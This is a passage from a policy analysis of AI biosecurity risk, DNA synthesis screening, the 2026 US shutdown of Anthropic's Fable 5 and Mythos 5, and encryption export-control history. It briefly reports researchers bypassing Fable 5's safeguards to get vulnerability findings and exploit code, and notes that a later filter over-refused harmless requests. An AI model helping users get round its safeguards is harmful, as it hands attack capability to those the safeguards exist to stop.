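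Strict limits on foreign access could hinder science, because 29% of the models with known developers came from international collaborations. Drug development has also needed the help these tools offer. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2012. A restriction that slows the search for treatments also leads to deaths, even if nobody can identify the patients.

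A government can reduce that downside by restricting only a few tools. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the medium and high risk levels than at the lower ones, and just over half of the leading tools in the Global Risk Index needed no immediate action. Most tools could therefore stay open while officials concentrate on the few projects that combine dangerous capabilities with data nobody else has.

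## How much of the biological risk depends on access to a model?

Even a restriction that kept a dangerous model from everyone who might misuse it would remove only the risk that the model adds. People made biological weapons before AI existed, so the value of a restriction depends on how much harder an attack would be without the model.

### From intention to harm

Someone who wants to start an epidemic must learn how to do it, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent in a laboratory and release it before anyone intervenes. Failure at any stage ends the attempt. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly divides an attack into stages to estimate the effect of AI. Its model has six parameters and draws on past attacks, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

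An AI model could help with the first stage by collecting and explaining scattered information, and with laboratory work by suggesting why an experiment failed. GovAI expects that future systems may also help attackers plan an operation and avoid detection. A chatbot cannot supply a sample or give a beginner manual skill, though it might offer advice on both.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone attempting a biological attack has a 30% chance of learning enough, a 40% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 50% chance of releasing the agent. The chance of completing all four stages is 0.3%. If a model doubles the chances of learning enough and of succeeding in the laboratory, the total rises to 1.2%. A restriction on the model that nobody could get around would bring it back to 0.3%. But a control on materials that cut the 40% to 8% would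 lower the total to 0.24%, even with the model available to everyone. Because the chances multiply, a strong barrier at one stage also limits how much help at the other stages can raise the total.

If a model multiplies the chance of success by *R*, the share of the risk that depends on the model is 1 − 1/*R*. The share is 29% for *R* = 1.4 and 80% for *R* = 5. A model might also persuade more people to try, which would increase the share, but no trial of novices can measure that.

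### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence on *R* comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

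Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was therefore 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

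In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals share an upper limit by coincidence.) Participants with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The pooled estimate makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by more than about 2.6. It is consistent with no uplift, but also with a doubling, in which case half the risk at that stage would depend on the model. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and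 colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for leading models.

Five people completed the core sequence without AI, so restricting models would not have affected them. They were still far from being able to make a weapon, but their success shows that no rule about AI can remove all of the risk.

The implications for later models depend on why the 2025 models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows a technique better than text can. But the models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or reagents. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. More accurate models could remove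 the obstacle of bad advice even if users' skills did not improve.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design. Independent assessors judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them, which limits bias.

### Results that point the other way

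Results from an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States looked more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the result consistent with uplift but too small to establish it.

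Researchers at RAND are more worried about what models can explain. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that in December 2025 two of them showed that commercial models could help with the most difficult stage of assembling the genetic material of poliovirus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites a study that concluded that leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering the live virus. Uplift requires accurate guidance, but such guidance doesn't show that a novice would ask the right questions or carry out the answers correctly. In Hong's trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

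The strongest evidence of uplift comes from tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Novices with mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not using them as effectively as possible. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

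The two trials are easier to reconcile if models help much more with knowledge than with laboratory work. A fourfold gain in accuracy does not make an attack four times as likely. If half of all attackers would have found the necessary knowledge anyway, even a perfect model could only double the chance of passing that stage, and most attackers would still fail in the laboratory.

Some developers have published their own tests, which also stop at the planning stage. Amazon's researchers and their consultants had people with minimal scientific training write attack plans, then asked experts to grade the plans without knowing who had used a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones.

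Reflection, another developer, tested its Beam model in November 2026 against Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using one of the two models, and the Beam group's plans scored lower. This comparison is useful to a government considering a restriction because it helps show what a new model adds to one that people can already download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The test is weak evidence for that conclusion because it was small and only compared the two models, both of which could help novices. Reflection also had an interest in releasing Beam. It is now in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

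### What experts expect from safeguards

No experiment can measure the yearly chance of an epidemic, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate it. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their estimates of the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. On those figures, 80% of the 1.5% risk would depend on AI.

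In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, respondents also considered a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median expert put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made it harder for users to bypass their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. The two measures together would therefore remove almost all of the increase. Because the estimate combines them, it does not show how much screening alone would reduce the risk if users removed the safeguards from an open-weight model.

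These are opinions about events with almost no precedent, from a panel that the institute recruited partly at workshops on AI and biosecurity. Forecasters have also underestimated what models can do and overestimated how much they help in the laboratory. The online summary *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* says that panel members did not expect the specified capabilities before 2030, although models had already reached some of them, so the risk may have risen sooner than they thought. A separate group of experts and skilled forecasters predicted that models would raise completion of Hong's core sequence from 12% to 27%, but the trial found no such increase. If the survey's respondents assumed a similar link between test scores and laboratory success, their 1.5% estimate is too high for the models that Hong tested.

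Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that uncertain data and unwritten laboratory skills make uplift hard to measure rigorously. Many were still confident that governments could reduce the risk now by combining controls on AI with controls on biological materials, including screening DNA orders.

### How screening works

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that synthesise it to order. Under synthesis screening, the company first compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA before deciding whether to fill the order.

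Screening works the same way whether the customer used an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. It also covers part of the risk that would exist without AI. An anonymous expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* suggests that screening may be easier to enact and enforce than rules on AI tools, especially those with open weights. A supplier has an address, a bank account and a product to deliver, which regulators can act on.

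Screening DNA orders does not protect against someone who gets a pathogen from nature or a poorly guarded laboratory. Customers can also bypass the supplier by using benchtop synthesisers to make DNA in their own laboratories. Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, warns in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that database comparisons become less reliable as AI produces sequences less like those in nature. The biological design tools that universities have already published could therefore weaken screening, and regulators will have to keep updating it.

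### Rules in the United States

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies developed screening software in the following years, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, due within 90 days.

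The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

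The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, including the amateur attackers that governments worry about most. Private funding supports an estimated 25% of human-pathogen research in the United States. A supplier with only private customers can ignore the policy, and a future president can change it.

Only Congress can close this gap for the whole country. On 3 June 2026, scientists, AI companies, former officials and DNA manufacturers published an open letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organise the letter. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 signatories.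 The AI companies were asking Congress to regulate another industry, which would burden them little, but leaders of that industry signed too. Gammack explains that a supplier might want regulation because screening costs money and delays orders, so a competitor that skips it may win the business.

Bills are pending in both chambers of Congress. The Senate version, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

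### Gaps between countries

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes screening as a central part of biosecurity policy in the United States, the European Union, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The legal force of these policies varies. Britain issued voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024, while the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, and bars individuals from buying them. These requirements do not oblige suppliers to check every DNA order.

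Elsewhere there may be no rule. Zakaria and colleagues report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without announcing it. Many governments in low- and middle-income countries have not yet considered the issue, so they may be easier to persuade than governments that oppose screening.

How much these gaps matter depends on whether attackers can find them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 targets of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. The funder wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and those that do catch 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who orders from one random supplier then has a 72% chance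 of being caught, and one who orders from two has a 92% chance of being caught at least once. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid being caught by ordering from one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

### What one country gains from each control

Screening is a weakest-link problem too, but one country has more influence over foreign DNA suppliers than over foreign developers of open-weight models. Suppliers want customers in large markets, while a university that gives its model away has no sales to lose. The new American policy restricts which suppliers federally funded buyers may use, so a foreign company that wants their business has to meet the American standard. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that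 such requirements could spread screening around the world through economic incentives.

The gains from a release restriction and a screening law also last for different lengths of time. If the survey's medians are right, the annual risk is 0.3% without a dangerous AI capability and 1.5% with it. If country A leads and its restriction delays the capability everywhere by four months, it avoids about 0.4 percentage points of risk once. A could repeat the gain with each new capability as long as it kept its lead. If A's screening law stops 20% of attempts worldwide, it removes 0.3 points in every year that the capability is available, so its total reduction exceeds that of the single delay in the second year. The law would also remove a fifth of the 0.3% risk that does not depend on AI.

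The 20% figure is invented and could be far too high. If the law stopped only 2% of attempts because attackers easily found suppliers that do not screen, it would take more than 13 years to match the four-month delay. A screening law might achieve very little abroad if the country has few DNA suppliers and a small market. But if a country has no leading AI developer, restricting its own models would cause no delay, while screening would at least make its suppliers harder to misuse.

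Screening also interferes less with research. Most customers order harmless sequences for legitimate purposes and can keep their access, whereas a restricted model is unavailable to everyone who fails to qualify. One of Sentinel Bio's targets is cheap and easy access for legitimate customers.

A government can restrict a model's release to reduce the risk before screening is ready. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to pass a law giving the Commerce Department a year after passage to write binding screening rules. If a developer planned to release a dangerous model eight months into that year, a four-month delay would keep it from the public until the rules were in place. If Congress never passes the law, some suppliers will still be free to skip screening when the delay ends.

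## What happened when the United States restricted access to its own models?

Since 2025 the US government has twice tried to control who can obtain the most advanced American models. The first attempt was a rule on exporting model weights, which companies never had to comply with. The second took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 and is the closest thing so far to a practical test of a restriction by one country.

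### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some closed models. To guard against theft, the bureau wanted companies to store the most advanced weights abroad only under strict security. The rule placed no new limits on hosted access, so people in other countries could still have used the models over the internet.

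The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The bureau would normally have approved exports to 18 allies and partners and refused exports to other countries. Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with fewer calculations than the most advanced published one. The second exemption resembled an automatic foreign availability test, because once someone published a model above the threshold, the control would have applied only to closed models trained with at least as many calculations.

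However, the amount of computation used to train a model is a crude guide to what it can do. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of the threshold, so Chinese companies could have published models close in ability to the controlled ones without triggering the exemption. The threshold was also far too high for biological models. The bureau cited the danger of models trained on biological sequences as one reason for acting, but the largest biological design tools took about 10²⁴ calculations to train, a hundredth of the threshold.

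On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule therefore produced no evidence about whether controlling model weights slows their spread. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

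### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful exchanges. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cyber security. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

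On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

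The government and Anthropic described the danger differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and previously known. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

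An existing dispute with Anthropic makes the government's motives harder to judge. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms the Pentagon wanted (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its model as too dangerous to release widely.

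The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations that defend critical infrastructure. There are more than 100 of them, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). His letter, published in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempts the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June, after government researchers had tested a new safeguard, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

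| From | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

### Was it an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 export-control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the second power an odd basis for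 an order against all foreign nationals. The order required a licence for a Canadian accountant as well as for a Russian intelligence officer, and Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses concerned him.

More fundamentally, Anthropic may not have exported anything, since users of a hosted model receive only its answers. According to the blog essay, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it under a rule the bureau issued in 2016. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

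The government could reply that access to a hosted model gradually gives away the technology, because foreign developers can distil the model. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to source code. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a dangerous answer might itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled cyber tool. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or tools.

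An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. That removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule, so a future order of this kind would meet the same objections. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of its control list. Developers would then know in advance which models concerned the government.

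### Was the capability available elsewhere?

Anthropic tried to reproduce the Amazon researchers' findings with other models. It reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The government did not restrict the other models. If these results are correct, the directive did not delay access to the capabilities the researchers had used in Fable 5.

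Anthropic was defending its own product, and its tests covered only the cases in Amazon's report. Lutnick gave no evidence to counter the results. It is hard to see how code that Haiku 4.5 could also write was a cyber weapon, but officials may have feared that the same method would unlock much more.

Access to Mythos 5's full abilities would have been a different matter, because Anthropic says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other. Nobody could download a substitute with those full abilities in June 2026. Anthropic says the reported method did not reach them and that testers had found no bypass that opened them up broadly. The shutdown could therefore prevent serious misuse mainly if someone was about to find such a bypass. If the chance of that were 5% a month, a figure invented for illustration, keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days would remove about three percentage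 points of risk. The same monthly risk would return with the model unless its safeguards had improved.

Four days into the shutdown, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the eight models that had reproduced the exploit. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software flaws. Attackers could now get this level of help by downloading the model, which American officials had no way to withdraw.

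### Who lost access?

The directive was very effective, measured by the number of people who lost access. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access in one evening because of a single letter.

Hardly any of those people meant harm, though, and nationality is a poor way to identify those who did. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the restriction would have cut off a British hospital from Fable 5 but not an American criminal. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, told his followers that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China was now keeping the best American models from Britain.

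Defenders lost access to the version meant for them. More than 80 cyber-security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security, a cyber-security news site. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argues that the shutdown, intended to stop attackers, hurt defenders. Nobody has measured how many vulnerabilities went unrepaired as a result. But the first two weeks were the reverse of Commey's defender-first window, because defenders lost the strongest tool while attackers kept every substitute they already had.

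From 26 to 30 June, the policy became a defender-first window, in which approved American organisations had Mythos 5 and the public had neither model. Lutnick could have started with this arrangement, because Anthropic already knew who its Glasswing partners were, and exempting them would have been much easier than checking the nationality of every Fable 5 user. On 30 June, the company was still negotiating access for its foreign partners, who also defend software that Americans use.

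The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned at the time that restricting foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Did the pause make the model safer?

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong, which suggests the improvement was modest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the classifier as one filter aimed at one technique.

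When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. The new filter therefore made Fable 5 harder to misuse in one way but did little to limit what an attacker could learn overall.

It also blocks more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of refusals on basic biology questions and of tighter limits on coding. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to the weaker model and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

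Anthropic's promises may be more valuable than the filter. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale would take account of how many kinds of attack a bypass assists, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, how hard it is to discover, and how far it takes a user beyond tools that are already available. The two sides had disagreed about the last of these in June, and an agreed way to measure it might have settled the matter before anyone lost access.

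It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have conceded as much without the shutdown. If Sacks is right that the company had refused to act, the directive gave officials leverage they had lacked. But Anthropic had already been working with the government for weeks on a voluntary testing scheme, which President Trump established by executive order on 2 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government preview before their general release in July, and that required no shutdown.

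### Why the episode says little about biology

The directive shows that a government can have a hosted model switched off quickly, and this would also hold if the danger were biological. Most of the other lessons depend on features of cyber security.

Anthropic could find out within days whether other models could substitute for the restricted one by giving eight models the same software and seeing which found the flaws. Nobody can check a claim about biological uplift that way, and even the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues left the answer uncertain. A government with a similar report about pathogens would have to act without knowing whether the restricted model offered anything new.

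An 18-day pause is also too short to help vaccine developers much. An attacker who needed months of laboratory work might keep using the answers a model had already given and be delayed very little. The lack of a known disaster is not evidence that the pause worked, because catastrophic biological attacks are so rare that there very probably would not have been one in those 18 days anyway.

The case involved two hosted language models from one company, so it is not evidence about restricting a biological design tool whose code and weights a university has already published.

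### Did users move to Chinese models?

Many critics predicted that the directive would send customers to foreign suppliers. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch to alternatives, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that governments that see Washington cut off a model have a strong incentive to build their own or find a less restrictive partner.

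The best available usage data come from the routing service OpenRouter. Fortune (2026) reported in August that American models' share of OpenRouter's traffic had fallen from roughly 70% to about 30% in a year, while Chinese models' share was more than 60%. By mid-July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Chinese models accounted for a record 58% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) that American firms used on the platform.

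These figures show a large shift towards Chinese models, but they do not show that the directive caused it. The shift took place over a year, while the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. Fortune's commentary attributes the shift to price and performance. The investor Tunguz found in OpenRouter's data that new models also cause surges in use, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the shutdown. Separating these influences would require daily figures showing which models Fable 5's users switched to on 12 June and whether they came back in July. Many probably switched to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which were both still available, rather than to a Chinese model.

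OpenRouter's figures also cover only part of the market, since they leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Because the figures count tokens, they give great weight to automated systems that process huge amounts of text with the cheapest model. Tunguz cautions that open models still account for only a fraction of all AI use.

The directive may have had a slower effect that would not appear in one summer's usage data. A German company that lost access to Fable 5 without warning has a reason to run a model on its own servers, where no foreign government can switch it off, but it might not make the change until its next contract is due.

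The effect on safety depends partly on what the new models will do for the few users who mean harm. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed. In later tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Someone who switches from Fable 5 to a downloaded Chinese model also avoids Fable 5's classifiers and its developer's monitoring for misuse.

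### Publishing safer American weights

American developers could respond to displacement by publishing good open-weight models of their own. The open letter Microsoft published treats open weights as part of American leadership in AI. American developers already publish some open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Tunguz notes that Arcee, an American laboratory, has recently performed strongly on OpenRouter.

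The safety argument for releasing American models that people can run on their own servers is that many will run such a model even if the US government objects, so they should have one whose developer excluded the most dangerous data from training, as the Arc Institute did for Evo 2. A well-tested American model would suit a German company that fears another shutdown. It would also suit a security team that needs to analyse an attack when hosted models refuse to help, as happened to Hugging Face's staff in July.

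But a safer alternative does little to prevent attacks, because it attracts people who weren't planning any. In the example of 10,000 users, five of whom mean harm, an excellent American model might attract all 9,995 harmless users and none of the five, who would choose whichever model helped them most. Publishing it could even increase the risk if foreign developers built on it or someone restored the missing knowledge. The policy makes most sense for a model that adds little to what people can already download, because releasing it then adds little risk and still gives ordinary users a better choice.

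The 2025 weights rule would have allowed all this because it exempted published models. An order like the June directive, which came three days after release, would be too late to restrict published weights.

### Banning Chinese models at home

Some American officials have suggested the opposite approach, which is to restrict the use of Chinese open models in the United States. Washington had already moved a little in that direction in May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced both the rescission of the weights rule and new guidance warning of the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models.

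Amodei, whose company would gain from less Chinese competition, does not think a ban would prevent misuse, because malicious users are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Criminals could still use a copy they had already downloaded or get one from a foreign website.

A ban would hurt the firms that obeyed it. The firms behind the 58% figure on OpenRouter would have to switch to other models, which might cost more. Security teams would lose a tool like the one Hugging Face used. Chinese developers could lose less than it seems, because a firm that runs free weights on its own servers, or rents them from an American host, may pay the developer nothing.

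Some better arguments for a ban are unrelated to pathogens. A government might not want its agencies to depend on a rival's software, or might want to give American developers a protected market where they can recover their costs. These aims could justify limits on government purchasing, or even a trade restriction, but achieving them should not count as reducing global risk.

The United States could do more to prevent misuse with a narrower rule requiring hosting companies on its territory to check their customers and watch for dangerous requests, whichever country the model came from. An amateur attacker would probably need a hosting company to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and would then have to find a careless one abroad. Legitimate firms could still use the model.

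## How did national controls on encryption and research papers work out?

The eighteen days without Fable 5 were too short to learn what happens when a government restricts software for years. The United States restricted encryption software this way. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption software and scientific papers are the closest precedents for model weights because people can copy all three at almost no cost.

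Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government bought encryption. Then IBM developed a standard method for civilian use, and academics including Whitfield Diffie invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted legal control over research papers on cryptography. It had to settle for a voluntary scheme in which authors could ask for its opinion before publishing. Export law gave it far more power over finished products.

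### Encryption for export

In the early 1990s US law still treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress had requested, found that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that more and more communications would become unreadable in the long run. The State Department could ignore whether similar products were already available abroad, which officials had to consider for ordinary dual-use goods.

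In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on easier approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In January 1996 an MIT student found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. Trying every 40-bit key on that machine would have taken 15 days, and trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years.

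No law limited the strength of encryption inside the United States. But American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and maintaining two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape offered its web browser as a free download with 40-bit encryption and sold a boxed version with 128-bit encryption. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration counted on companies' reluctance to make two versions and used export controls to influence what Americans could buy.

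### PGP and the Bernstein case

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, and then the case was dropped without explanation. MIT Press had by then printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book. Its later regulations exempted printed source code but required a licence to export the same code on a disk.

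Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method he had invented. The department told him he needed a licence for the source code, for a paper about the method and even for instructions in ordinary English. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that the export rules violated the First Amendment.

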